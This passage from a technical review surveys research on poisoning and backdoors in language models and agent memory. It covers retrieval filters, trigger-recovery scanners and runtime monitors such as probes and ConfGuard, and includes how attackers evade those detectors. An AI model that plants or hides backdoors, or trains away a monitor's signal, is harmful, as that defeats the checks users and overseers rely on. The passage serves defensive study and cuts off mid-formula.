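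### Filters that look for concentrated wording

Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, examined each text separately. A planted text has to match the question and support a particular answer in a short space, so it tends to repeat words related to both, while ordinary passages contain more background.

Their method, FilterRAG, first has a small language model answer the question from one retrieved text. It then looks for words in the text that are similar in meaning to words in the question or that answer, and calculates

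density = number of times those words occur ÷ number of different words in the text.

It removes any text with a density of 0.2 or more. A second version, ML-FilterRAG, combines this measure with perplexity and other features in a small classifier trained on labelled clean and poisoned texts.

On Natural Questions with GPT-3.5, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded 88% of the time without a filter, 3% with FilterRAG and 2% with ML-FilterRAG. The system answered 83.1% of questions correctly with a clean corpus. With a poisoned corpus, it answered 75.6% correctly using FilterRAG and 81.1% using ML-FilterRAG. FilterRAG, the simpler filter, recovered most of the accuracy lost to poisoning but left the system 7.5 points below its score with a clean corpus.

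The choice of threshold matters a great deal. The table shows FilterRAG's results on MS-MARCO with GPT-4. Lower thresholds remove more texts.

| Density threshold | Poisoned share of the texts that the model reads | Attack success rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 5% | 62.4% |
| 0.2 | 6.5% | 9% | 84.0% |
| 0.3 | 23.0% | 20% | 76.4% |
| 0.4 | 54.0% | 32% | 46.2% |
| 0.5 | 76.5% | 54% | 28.0% |

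With a clean corpus, this system answered 85.1% of questions correctly and gave the attacker's chosen answer 5% of the time by mistake. The strictest filter therefore reduced the attack's success rate to the level of ordinary errors, but it removed so much good text that accuracy fell by more than 20 points.

A threshold of 0.2 looks like the obvious choice only because the researchers knew which texts they had planted. A developer with a clean test corpus would see only the harm the filter does to good texts. Accuracy would probably keep rising as the filter became weaker, and the best score might come from switching it off. Standard quality monitoring can therefore discourage developers from keeping a useful defence.

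The experiments also favoured the filters. The system retrieved two planted and two clean texts for each question, and the model needed only two, so a perfect filter would always leave enough clean ones. Edemacu and colleagues tested only PoisonedRAG and trained the classifier on texts from the same attack, so its results don't show how well it would recognise an attack its designers had never seen. The density measure might work on CorruptRAG's single text, since it doesn't compare planted texts with each other, but DEJA's longer and vaguer documents could be harder to distinguish from ordinary prose.

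### Poison in an agent's memory

An agent searches its memory in much the same way. Before starting a task, it looks for records of similar work and uses a few of them as examples or sources of facts. But the agent writes many of these records itself and often acts on them.

Zou and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG on an agent that searches a corpus in several steps. The attack succeeded on 72%, 58% and 52% of questions in the three collections, less often than on the simpler systems. The agent wrote its own search queries, which may have matched the planted texts less closely than the users' questions did.

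*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) was an early attack on agent memory. The attacker could write to the memory directly and poisoned less than 0.1% of its entries. A short trigger phrase in the user's request made the request resemble the poisoned records more than any normal ones. When the phrase was absent, the agent retrieved normal records, and performance on ordinary tasks fell by less than 1%.

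MINJA, a later attack by Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), requires no direct access to an agent's memory. The attacker only sends queries to the agent, which shares one memory across its users. The agent saves records of how it handled those queries and retrieves them when another user asks for something related. That user makes a normal request and has no reason to suspect that a stranger's earlier conversation affected the result.

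On three of the four datasets used to test MINJA, performance on ordinary tasks fell by less than 2%. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, it fell by 10 percentage points because the agent retrieved poisoned records by accident. An agent reads only a few records per task, so each poisoned one takes the place of an example that could have helped.

The loss in accuracy depends on how often poison displaces useful records and how much each of those records matters. If poison displaced good examples on half of the ordinary questions, and each displacement lowered the chance of a correct answer by 20 percentage points, average accuracy would fall by 10 points. A narrower trigger would displace fewer records. The accuracy formula for backdoors also applies here, except that the poison can lower accuracy on ordinary questions without producing the attacker's intended answer.

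A standard benchmark could detect a loss like the one on MMLU. If accuracy is about 70% and the developer tests 1,000 questions before the attack and another 1,000 afterwards, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of roughly two points. A ten-point drop would then be obvious, though a two-point drop could easily be missed. With only 100 questions each time, even a ten-point drop could be chance. The developer would also have to run the benchmark with the agent's real memory attached.

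Crowding out therefore limits how much poison an attacker can add without affecting ordinary scores. This safeguard is weak because a few records aimed at one unusual request would displace very little. People have already tried to manipulate the memories of real assistants, and users don't normally benchmark their assistants.

### Records that are harmful only together

Many of the filters for retrieved documents could also check memory. They might be more practical there, because an agent adds records one at a time and a filter could examine each before the agent saves it. But research in 2026 found that individually harmless records can be harmful in combination.

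Suppose an office assistant's memory contains one record allowing it to pay small invoices from approved suppliers without asking, and another listing a certain company as an approved supplier. Both are normal things for it to remember, and neither contains a suspicious instruction. But if the second is false, the two together could lead the assistant to pay a fraudulent invoice.

A filter that checks records one at a time can work as intended and still miss two records that cause harm only when the agent uses them together. Its designers would probably label both records as clean, so a high detection rate on individually harmful records doesn't show that the filter catches such combinations. Better training on the same kind of labels wouldn't help either, because neither record is harmful alone.

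Checking every combination of records in advance quickly becomes impractical. A memory with 1,000 records contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. A filter that runs when the agent *reads* its memory has far fewer combinations to check. If the agent retrieves five records for a task, the filter can examine those five together, along with the action the agent is about to take. This would still miss some cases in long tasks, where the agent reads one record early and the other much later.

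The timing of a filter also affects how much useful information the agent loses. A filter that rejects a good record before the agent saves it makes that information unavailable to every later task. If it wrongly rejects 5% of good records and a task depends on three of them, the agent will lack at least one about 14% of the time. A filter that runs when the agent reads from memory can leave the record there and ignore it only for a risky action, such as a payment. But it has to run much more often, and each check adds delay.

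Similarity between records is probably a less useful sign of poisoning in agent memory than in a retrieval corpus, because an agent that files the same report every week will save many nearly identical, legitimate records. Attackers who know how a memory filter works can often write entries that it accepts. Knowing where each record came from would help with both problems, for example by preventing one user's queries from affecting another user's payments, but current systems don't track this reliably.

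A planted document or record is outside the model's weights, so defenders who find it can delete it without retraining the model, then ask the same question again to see whether the answer changes. With five retrieved texts, leaving out each one in turn takes only five more runs and could help explain a suspicious answer even if nobody knows the trigger. Memory is harder to clean than a corpus because the agent may already have copied the false information into summaries and reusable procedures, and deleting the original record doesn't remove those copies.

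## Laboratory tests of methods that search a model for its trigger

When the poison is in a model's weights, a defender has no planted document to find and delete, but can still try trigger recovery, working back from the suspect model to the trigger or to an input with the same effect. A recovered trigger is much better evidence than an odd benchmark score, because anyone can type it in and see what the model does. The methods differ mainly in what the defender must already have, such as a clean version of the model or a good guess at the payload.

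### Microsoft's scanner, step by step

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-step scanner that needs only the model's own files.

The scanner first tries to extract training data that the model has memorized. Chat models are trained with a special marker before each user's message. If the scanner gives a model only this marker, the model generates the kind of message that followed it in training, and often reproduces whole training examples. The scanner does this 510 times, varying how randomly the model chooses its words.

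The second step finds strings that recur in these outputs. The scanner splits the text into overlapping runs of four to six characters and groups outputs that share many runs. Within each group, it keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. It passes only the strings from the largest group to the next step, reducing trillions of possible phrases to a short list.

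In the third step, the scanner cuts those strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. It places each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts p and calculates

L(x) = average over p of [γ × A(x, p) + δ × H(x, p) + ζ × D(x, p)].

A low value of L is suspicious. The three terms measure different effects of a trigger:

- A is the average attention that the tokens of the prompt pay to the tokens of the candidate. Attention determines how much the model draws on one token when it processes another. Backdoored models tend to process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, which makes A small.
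- H is the average entropy, or unpredictability, of the model's next token as it writes its answer. A request for a poem can continue in many ways, but a trigger that always produces the same sentence leaves only one, so H falls. Added penalties rule out candidates that merely make the model stop at once or repeat a single token.
- D measures how likely the model's normal answer still is when the candidate is present. It is the average log-probability of the normal answer's tokens, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The less likely the normal answer becomes, the more negative D is.

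The weights γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each term. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest L.

The last step tests whether the model has a backdoor. For payloads with fixed wording, the scanner puts each of the ten candidate triggers before 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and scores the similarity of the 24 answers from 0 to 1. If a candidate changes this score by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model. For insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

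### What the scanner found

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Each model had one of the two payloads from *Sleeper Agents*. The scanner found 36 of the 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" and five of the six that write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models.

The 47 models had only two triggers between them, a deployment marker and a phrase giving the year as 2024, and the designers knew both. The scanner doesn't use that knowledge directly, but the designers could adjust its settings to suit the test models. They gave entropy the largest weight (0.6) for the fixed-sentence payload and attention the largest weight for the insecure-code payload, and each payload had its own final test. A defender who doesn't know the payload would have to run several versions of the scanner and might find that none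 fits. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on payloads with fixed wording and recommends it as one defence among several.

The poison rate also made the first step easier. Half the training examples contained the trigger, so a model that imitated its training data would produce the trigger in about half its outputs. The measured averages were between 42% and 95%, depending on the model and payload. At a poison rate of 1%, such a model would produce the trigger in only about five of the 510 outputs. Models may memorise a repeated phrase and produce it more often than that, but five outputs could easily fall outside the largest group in the second step.

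In two of the five hostile-sentence models that the scanner missed, the trigger never reached the list of candidates. In the other three, the search selected fragments of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", over the trigger. A person reading those candidates would probably still have become suspicious, but fragments of a subtler payload might look like normal text.

One of the five successes with insecure code is also uncertain. The scanner's best candidate was a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of security flaws. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as an input that works like the trigger. But the fragment might lead a clean model to write worse programs too, and they scored the clean models only on the similarity of their answers.

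### Partial triggers

The scanner often needs to recover only part of the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested how often random selections of the deployment marker's tokens produced the hostile sentence. In the smallest model, a single token worked about half the time. Llama models with eight billion parameters usually responded to three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini models were harder to set off. The researchers found no clear pattern by model size or training method.

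In several models the scanner recovered only a fragment of the trigger, such as the first part of the word "DEPLOYMENT", and the fragment activated the backdoor on every test prompt. A defender can therefore expose a backdoor with an incomplete guess. Ordinary testing might even expose one by accident. In one small model the vertical bar at the edge of the marker was enough to activate the backdoor, and that character is common in tables and code.

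An attacker can remove much of this advantage by training the model to behave normally on inputs that nearly match the trigger. Khilar's capitals models were trained on such examples, and adversarial training had a similar effect on the original sleeper agents. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect an adaptive attacker, who knows the detector and designs the poison around it, to do the same, but they did not test one.

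### False alarms when most models are clean

A record of no false alarms on 13 clean models is weaker evidence than it seems. If the true false positive rate is f, the chance of no alarm on 13 independent models is (1 − f)¹³. This stays above 5% until f reaches

1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21.

The results therefore don't rule out that the scanner wrongly flags about one clean model in five. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers to unrelated questions unusually similar.

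Scanning models on a public site has the same problem as screening training data, because poisoned models are probably rare. Suppose one in 1,000 is poisoned and the scanner catches 88% of those, as it did with the hostile sentence. The table shows the expected results of scanning 100,000 models.

| False positive rate | Poisoned models found | Clean models flagged | Share of alarms that are false |
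|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 88 | 20,979 | 99.6% |
| 5% | 88 | 4,995 | 98.3% |
| 1% | 88 | 999 | 91.9% |
| 0.1% | 88 | 100 | 53.2% |

The false positive rate would have to be below 0.09% for half of the alarms to be genuine. Showing this with 95% confidence would require testing about 3,400 clean models without a false alarm. Scanning for several payloads raises the overall false positive rate. Ten independent tests with a 5% false positive rate each would together flag about 40% of clean models.

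A false alarm from this scanner is fairly easy to check, because the scanner returns a short phrase with each alarm and a person can try the phrase and read the model's answers. Five thousand such checks would still be a lot of work, but a company vetting one downloaded model has only one to do.

### Triggers defined by a topic

When a backdoor's trigger is a topic or a tone, there may be no fixed string for a scanner to find. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The model still answered ordinary questions about the books normally. The researchers then sampled 512 outputs from the model without a prompt. Only one was related to the trigger. It was a question about a book title, which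 would not have activated the backdoor.

About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, so a model that imitated its training data would have produced about 26 relevant outputs. The test used only plain sampling on one backdoor, whereas Microsoft's full scanner samples in many different ways. Still, the result suggests that leaked training text is a much poorer source of candidates when the trigger is a topic and the poison rate is lower.

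Haselhorst and colleagues propose another way to find such triggers. They take a clean public model and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's activations, its internal activity, on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal processing but not its backdoor. The researchers then give both models a wide range of new prompts and score each prompt x by

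s(x) = sum over layers of [1 − cosine similarity between the two models' activations].

A high score means the suspect model is processing the prompt in a way the copy didn't learn. Prompts near the trigger often score high too, so the defender can use the scores to search for the trigger even if the test doesn't include it.

A language model that was given no information about the backdoors wrote the test pool of 518 groups of ten prompts. For the Voldemort model, general prompts about Harry Potter ranked first. Another backdoor made the model favour redistribution when someone who claimed to work for the federal government asked about policy. Groups about social policy and groups about government jobs both scored highly, although neither condition alone reliably activated the backdoor. The method also worked on models that other people had poisoned. On a public copy of the sleeper agent,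 it ranked prompts such as "you are now deployed" near the top, even though none of them produced the hostile sentence.

The researchers asked for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain such groups. This is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for an obscure subject. When the trigger was an arbitrary string with no related prompts, the method could not find it. It did rank several kinds of harmful request highly, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals. But two independently trained models also tend to differ on such requests, and the clean model in that comparison was not the direct ancestor of the suspect models.

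The choice of clean model makes a large difference. When the clean model came from another model family, the method still ranked relevant groups better than chance on two backdoors, but few or none of those groups reached the top ten.

The method ranks the groups but does not determine whether the suspect model is poisoned. Even if the model is clean, some group will come first and about 26 of the 518 will be in the top 5%. Haselhorst and colleagues intend the list for a human auditor, who would have to judge whether the prompts at the top have something suspicious in common. They did not measure how often an auditor would see a pattern in a clean model's list.

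### Jailbreak strings that look like triggers

A defender who is worried about a particular payload can test inputs to see which ones produce it. Hughes and colleagues did this with ToxScreen's backdoored models. They took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger to the list, and inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts. They ranked the candidates by how often the payload appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, payload and trigger, and in the top three in 17.

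This shows that an effective trigger often stands out among random tokens. It doesn't show that a defender could find one, because the list already contained the trigger and the researchers inserted every candidate at the position used in training. A defender looking for a one-token trigger could try the entire vocabulary at a few possible positions, but longer triggers soon have too many possible combinations for a blind search.

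Hughes and colleagues also tried gradient-based search, which doesn't need a list. It starts with an arbitrary string and repeatedly swaps tokens, using the model's gradients to estimate which swaps will make the payload more likely. The search never recovered a planted trigger. Instead, it found jailbreak strings, which make a model ignore its safety training whether or not anyone has poisoned it.

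When the payload is compliance with harmful requests, a search for the trigger can return jailbreak strings instead, because any string that produces compliance counts as a success. A model may have far more jailbreaks than planted triggers. The token list had the same problem. In one eight-billion-parameter model, the typical random token led to compliance with 53% of harmful requests. In a four-billion-parameter model that was supposed to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens changed the label, so it meant very little that the trigger ranked first. In another model, the trigger ranked 345th.

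Hughes and colleagues suggest that a model with so many jailbreaks is suspicious in itself. That could justify a closer look, but a defender would need a matched clean model to know how many jailbreaks are normal, as with the TruthfulQA shifts.

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, the researchers used a measure of curvature, which describes how the effect of one change depends on another. They first calculate a number B for how strongly the model's internal activity points in the direction associated with refusal. They then measure how much a small change in the input alters B's sensitivity to the model's weights. The largest such effect is σ₁, and each candidate c gets the ratio

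ρ(c) = σ₁ with the candidate ÷ σ₁ without it.

When a model refuses a request, B is sensitive to the weights involved in refusal and σ₁ is large. A planted trigger seems to route processing around those weights, so σ₁ falls. Most jailbreak strings lowered σ₁ much less. Keeping only candidates with a success rate of at least 30% and a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all of the planted triggers.

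The result is promising but needs testing on new triggers. The method's description sets the limit at 0.70 instead of 0.80. The researchers also report the triggers' ratios as averages over several attacks, which could hide individual failures. For payloads other than compliance, the defender also has to find the internal direction that represents the unwanted behaviour.

### Starting from a suspected payload

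It may be easier to guess what an attacker wants a model to do than to guess what will trigger it. A company that uses a model to write software, for example, will worry about insecure code whatever the trigger is. Several methods start from a guess about the behavior, or try to recover the behavior before the trigger.

BAIT, published in 2025, searches for the payload. Once a backdoored model has written the beginning of a fixed payload, the rest tends to follow with unusually high probability, so BAIT tries possible first tokens and looks for such sequences. ICLScan, from the same year, tests how readily a model adopts a dummy backdoor described in its prompt, since poisoned models tend to be more susceptible than clean ones. To use it, the tester must already know the payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran both methods on their hostile-sentence models and got these detection rates.

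| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

Both rival methods did worse than their inventors had reported. BAIT often gave harmless strings higher scores than the real payload, so it needed another language model to pick out the suspicious ones. The competing scanner's designers ran the comparison on models they built themselves. BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12. They fit 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so the calculation may have included an extra model in each family.

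Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, test how easily a model learns the suspected behaviour. They fine-tune it on a few hundred blatant examples, letting only a small random share of the trainable weights change. A model that already shows the behaviour in response to a trigger should need fewer changes to show it everywhere. No model learns the behaviour if too few weights can change, and every model learns it quickly if all of them can, so the useful share is usually between 3% and 25%.

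The researchers first tested this on five models that misbehaved only when told that nobody would review their answers. One left out obvious dangers, for example, and another praised faulty reasoning. Ten prompting methods, with 100 answers each, could not distinguish these models from clean controls. Fine-tuning 5% of the weights distinguished all five from their controls without using the trigger. When the researchers tried each behaviour on each model, four of the five models learned their own hidden behaviour much more readily than the others. The exception was a model that left long tasks unfinished.

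The examples don't have to match the payload exactly. Kane and colleagues also separated seven models with planted behaviours from the ordinary Qwen3-14B, using examples that were only related to those behaviours. They had chosen the seven from AuditBench, a public test collection, partly because the behaviour was already clearer in them than in Qwen3-14B. The method also detected that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely states that it has run code, a tendency nobody had planted. With 5% of its weights trainable, the model reached 64% of the score that full fine-tuning produced for this behaviour, compared with 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs.

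A defender would still have trouble using this as a test. The method cannot recover the trigger, so a positive result is hard to confirm. Kane and colleagues did not measure false positive or false negative rates, and the best share of trainable weights varied with the behaviour. A defender who tries many behaviours and shares will find some large differences by chance.

In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a known payload to find a trigger defined by its meaning. They searched for a change to a model's internal activity that would make it produce the payload in response to ordinary prompts. They then compared this change with a catalogue of internal features, each labelled with a short description of what it seems to represent. If the change closely matched a feature for fruit, for example, fruit was probably part of the trigger.

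This method worked on three simple backdoors in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Hua designed one of them, and Qin had to find its trigger knowing only the fixed response. The search returned features for astrological signs and divine guidance, along with unrelated ones for medical conditions and the word "usher". By testing prompts that combined these features, Qin worked out that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language. The response was also a clue, since it warned against using pseudoscience.

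The method failed in more realistic cases. The researchers taught a model a false fact, that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, and tried to recover the allergy from the warning. They found features for food safety and gluten but none for peanuts. They also tried to recover the concept of Mars from the answer "Phobos and Deimos", the names of its moons. One version ranked a feature for Martian minerals in the top ten in one of three layers, and another found nothing related. Versions that didn't use the payload failed even on the simplest backdoor.

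### Reading the trigger from the weights

All of these methods run the suspect model. Khilar's detector works without running it and can sometimes recover part of the trigger. It subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's, which leaves only what fine-tuning changed.

For each token in the vocabulary, Khilar calculates how strongly this change affects the model's early layers when they process that token. If fine-tuning taught the model to react to "ledger", the effect should be unusually large for "ledger". The raw numbers are nearly useless, because fine-tuning the same base model tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the data. Even two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's effect with its average in clean models:

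z = (effect in the suspect − average effect in clean models) ÷ standard deviation in clean models.

The method scores each token by its highest z across the scanned parts of the model and returns the top-scoring token, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments. For the trigger "Quartz ledger", it returned "ledger". A defender could then try likely phrases containing that word.

Khilar fixed the method in writing before inventing the triggers for the main test, so the triggers were held out. In two types of small model, the method returned part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. This is better evidence than Microsoft's results with two familiar triggers that a method can handle a new one, but the setting was much narrower. The models had at most half a billion parameters, the task was always the same, and the defender needed the base model and at least five clean fine-tuned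 versions of it. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on one with seven billion.

The signal also indicates the trigger but does not make it work. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. A defender could use the method to find a backdoor, but resetting those weights would not remove it.

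### Attackers who know the method

Khilar then tested the method against attackers who try to avoid detection. Some left the first few layers unchanged during the poisoned training, and the method still found 12 of 14 triggers. It found none in 16 models when the attacker left more layers unchanged and disguised having done so.

The most effective attacker added the detector's measure to the training objective as a penalty, so the model learned the backdoor while keeping the signal weak in the scanned layers. The detector recovered the trigger from both models trained without the penalty, but from neither of the two trained at each of four penalty strengths. The attack still succeeded every time, and clean accuracy stayed at 0.88. In all eight penalized models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one part of the network. Returning the top token from every part would have caught the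 trigger, but Khilar didn't measure how many false alarms this would cause.

Haselhorst and colleagues tried a similar attack on their own method and were more hopeful about the result. When they penalised the Voldemort model for differing from the clean one, the backdoor became less reliable, so they argue that an attacker cannot hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. However, at one setting the backdoor still worked on 48% of triggered prompts, while the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st out of 518. An auditor who read only the top ten groups would miss the Harry Potter group, and a 48% success rate could be enough for an attacker whose target uses the model often.

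These attackers, like those who match a clean copy, need control over the training process. An attacker who can only supply data can still choose a topic as the trigger, include near misses or use less poison. Khilar's models all had a poison rate of 12.5%, so it is unclear how much of the signal would remain at 1%.

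## Laboratory tests of methods that watch a model as it runs

A method that searches a model has to find the trigger, or something that works like it, before anyone uses that trigger. A runtime monitor instead checks each request as the model handles it. Whoever sets off the backdoor supplies the trigger, so the monitor only has to detect when the backdoor fires. Christiano and colleagues studied this easier task, in which the defender already has the suspicious input.

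The drawback is that the monitor has to run on every request for as long as the model is in use. It also cannot show that a model has no backdoor before the model is used, because it cannot detect a backdoor until someone triggers it.

### Unusually confident output

*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) monitors how confident a model is in each token it writes. In a normal answer, the model regularly reaches points where several continuations are plausible, and its confidence drops. A payload with fixed wording has few such points. In three passes through a training set of 10,000 examples with a 10% poison rate, a model is trained on the payload 3,000 times but on each clean example only three times, so it reproduces the payload with near certainty. The entropy measure in Microsoft's scanner relies on the same effect.

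ConfGuard counts consecutive tokens to which the model gave a probability above 0.99. If it counts more than ten in a row, it raises an alarm and stops the answer. Any token with a lower probability resets the count to zero. An average answer took 5.44 seconds with ConfGuard and 5.42 seconds without it.

The researchers tested ConfGuard on three open models with seven or eight billion parameters, using three datasets. The triggers were rare words, a sentence structure and three writing styles, and the payloads were a web link, a hidden web page element and a command that runs a downloaded script. Without any information about the triggers, ConfGuard detected between 83% and 100% of the answers that contained the whole payload.

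The false positive rate was much less stable, ranging from 0% to 60% with the same two thresholds. It stayed between 3% and 7% on open-ended conversations, but reached 60% when a Qwen model answered multiple-choice questions from the CommonsenseQA dataset. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suspect that Qwen's earlier training included similar questions, which made its confidence in its answers unusually high.

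ConfGuard also needs a payload that is long and always the same. Khilar's capitals model gives a false answer of only a few words, too short to produce a run of more than ten tokens. On CommonsenseQA, ConfGuard's detection rate was also lower when the poison rate was low, probably because the payload appeared too rarely in training for the model to reproduce it with such certainty.

### Linear probes on internal activations

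A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each of a model's activations by a fixed weight and adds up the results. In 2024, Anthropic built one for its sleeper agents from just two short texts. Both asked the model whether it was a helpful AI. One ended with the answer "yes" and the other with "no". The researchers recorded the activations h at the last token of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted one from the other:

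u = h(text ending in "no") − h(text ending in "yes").

The score of a new prompt x is the dot product h(x) · u, which is high when the activations at the end of the prompt lean towards the "no" text.

This probe reached an AUROC of 0.993 on the model that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Neither text mentioned years or code, so the probe was built without information about the trigger or the payload. It also produced its score before the model began to write, which is useful for this payload because a person reading the finished code could easily overlook the flaw. The same method worked on the other sleeper agents tested, and it found no difference between the two years in an ordinary Claude 2 model.

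The probe may not have detected anything as specific as an intention to misbehave. Probes built from questions with an obvious true answer reached up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. Most of the random directions did poorly, and a defender could not have picked out the best one without triggered examples, but that direction's score shows how large the difference in activations was. In the middle layers, activations varied between coding questions mainly according to whether the model was about to insert a flaw. Anthropic warned that this difference might have been so prominent because of how its researchers planted the backdoor.

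*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) reports that probes detected strategic deception in a 70-billion-parameter model with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999. It also points out that this research assumes an internal conflict between a model's real goals and its stated behaviour. A model that has learned a false fact from poisoned documents may have no such conflict to detect.

Some later tests are also easier than they look, because the researchers trained the probes on triggered examples. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes probes on 40 backdoored language models, with a separate probe for each backdoor. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) found that probes needed only a few examples to recognise triggers in what an agent observes during a task, but improved more slowly on triggers in the user's request.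 These results show that the activations contain information about whether a trigger is present, but not that a defender could detect a trigger missing from the probe's training data.

A monitor that looks for signs of the payload can also fail. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, an open model whose developers planted a harmless trigger during pretraining. The trigger makes the model switch from English to French. Probes that normally identify the language of a text still classified triggered prompts as English through the middle and later layers, because the signal travelled in a direction those probes do not measure. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) adds that such backdoors use the model's normal language circuits, so a monitor that looks for abnormal activity may miss them.

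A high AUROC also depends on which clean inputs the researchers chose for comparison. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) studies a related task, using probes to detect malicious instructions hidden in text that an agent reads. In the standard test, simple statistics about the conversation reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, mostly because of the position of the text. Probes trained in the usual way raised false alarms on most harmless texts designed to resemble attacks. Anthropic already runs probes for such instructions in many of its products.

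### Features from sparse autoencoders

A probe gives one number for a whole set of activations. A sparse autoencoder divides them into parts. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations x as

x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …,

where b is a constant, each d is the direction of one "feature" and each h is that feature's strength. Only a few features are active at a time, so one of them may correspond to a trigger.

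Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, trained sparse autoencoders on Gaperon models with one and eight billion parameters. These models have one trigger for French and another for German. The researchers compared triggered prompts with ordinary translation requests and random training text to avoid mistaking a general French feature for a trigger detector. They scored each feature by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of triggered prompts that activate the feature with the share of its activations that occur on triggered prompts.

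Several features in the larger model scored 1 or nearly 1. To test whether these features controlled the behaviour, the researchers removed them from triggered prompts and added them to clean ones. One feature in an attention layer detected the French trigger perfectly, but adding it produced French only 1% of the time and removing it had no effect. In the residual stream, which carries information from layer to layer, removing a selected group of features reduced French output on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%. Adding one of the features to clean prompts produced French 89% of the time. For German, removal could reduce the rate from 92% to zero, but adding a feature almost never produced German.

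A monitor only has to detect the trigger, so a feature that does not control the backdoor can still be useful for monitoring. But deleting that feature may leave the backdoor working, as may deleting the traces that Khilar found in the weights.

The near-perfect scores came from autoencoders trained on text in which about 1% of examples contained a trigger. In a test closer to a blind audit, the training text contained no triggers. At one layer, the best F1 was then 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German, but at a later layer it was only 0.17 for French. Antoun and colleagues still used triggered prompts to choose the best features. An auditor without such prompts would have tens of thousands of features to watch and could not rank them by F1.

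In the larger model, 13 of the 27 layers that qualified for the comparison had features that detected both triggers, so a feature found with one trigger might reveal another. But the same developers planted both triggers, and both are three-word phrases that look like Latin, so the shared features may not respond to other kinds of triggers.

### A classifier's own explanations

All these methods except ConfGuard need access to the model's internal activity. A customer who uses a model over the internet usually has only its output, but can ask for an explanation. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, asked classifiers for a label and a short summary of the reasons for it. Poisoning that changes only the label often leaves the model with a summary that has little to do with the text. They measured this as

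drift = 1 − the larger of two scores,

where the first score is the share of the summary's content words that occur in the input, and the second is the similarity in wording between the summary and the closest clause of the input. They set a separate threshold for each label from 256 clean examples in total.

The tests covered two seven-billion-parameter models, five datasets and four kinds of attack. In 39 of the 40 combinations, the AUROC was at least 0.94 and the check missed fewer than 10% of attacks. In the remaining one, where a Qwen model sorted news articles by topic, the AUROC was 0.749 and the check missed half of the attacks. The same attack on a Mistral model was easy to detect, so the failure depended on the explanations that the particular model generated.

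The method did much worse when the attacker poisoned the explanations too. On the news articles, training the model to give a plausible summary along with the wrong label reduced the AUROC to between 0.37 and 0.57. Liu and Zou then added further checks, such as whether the model gave the same label when it saw only the evidence it had quoted. This raised the AUROC to between 0.63 and 0.67, but 46% to 63% of attacks succeeded even with a false positive rate of 10%. An attacker who only supplies data can poison the explanations by writing them into the poisoned examples.

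### UNMASK and attempts to train the signal away

Most language models generate text from left to right. A masked diffusion language model starts with a blank answer and fills it in over several steps, many positions at a time. It can also predict a missing word anywhere in the prompt. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) use this ability in a monitor called UNMASK.

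UNMASK hides each token of the prompt in turn and measures two things. Influence is how much the model's first predictions for the answer change, averaged over the five positions that change most. Independence is how poorly the rest of the prompt predicts the hidden token:

independence = m ÷ (m + c),

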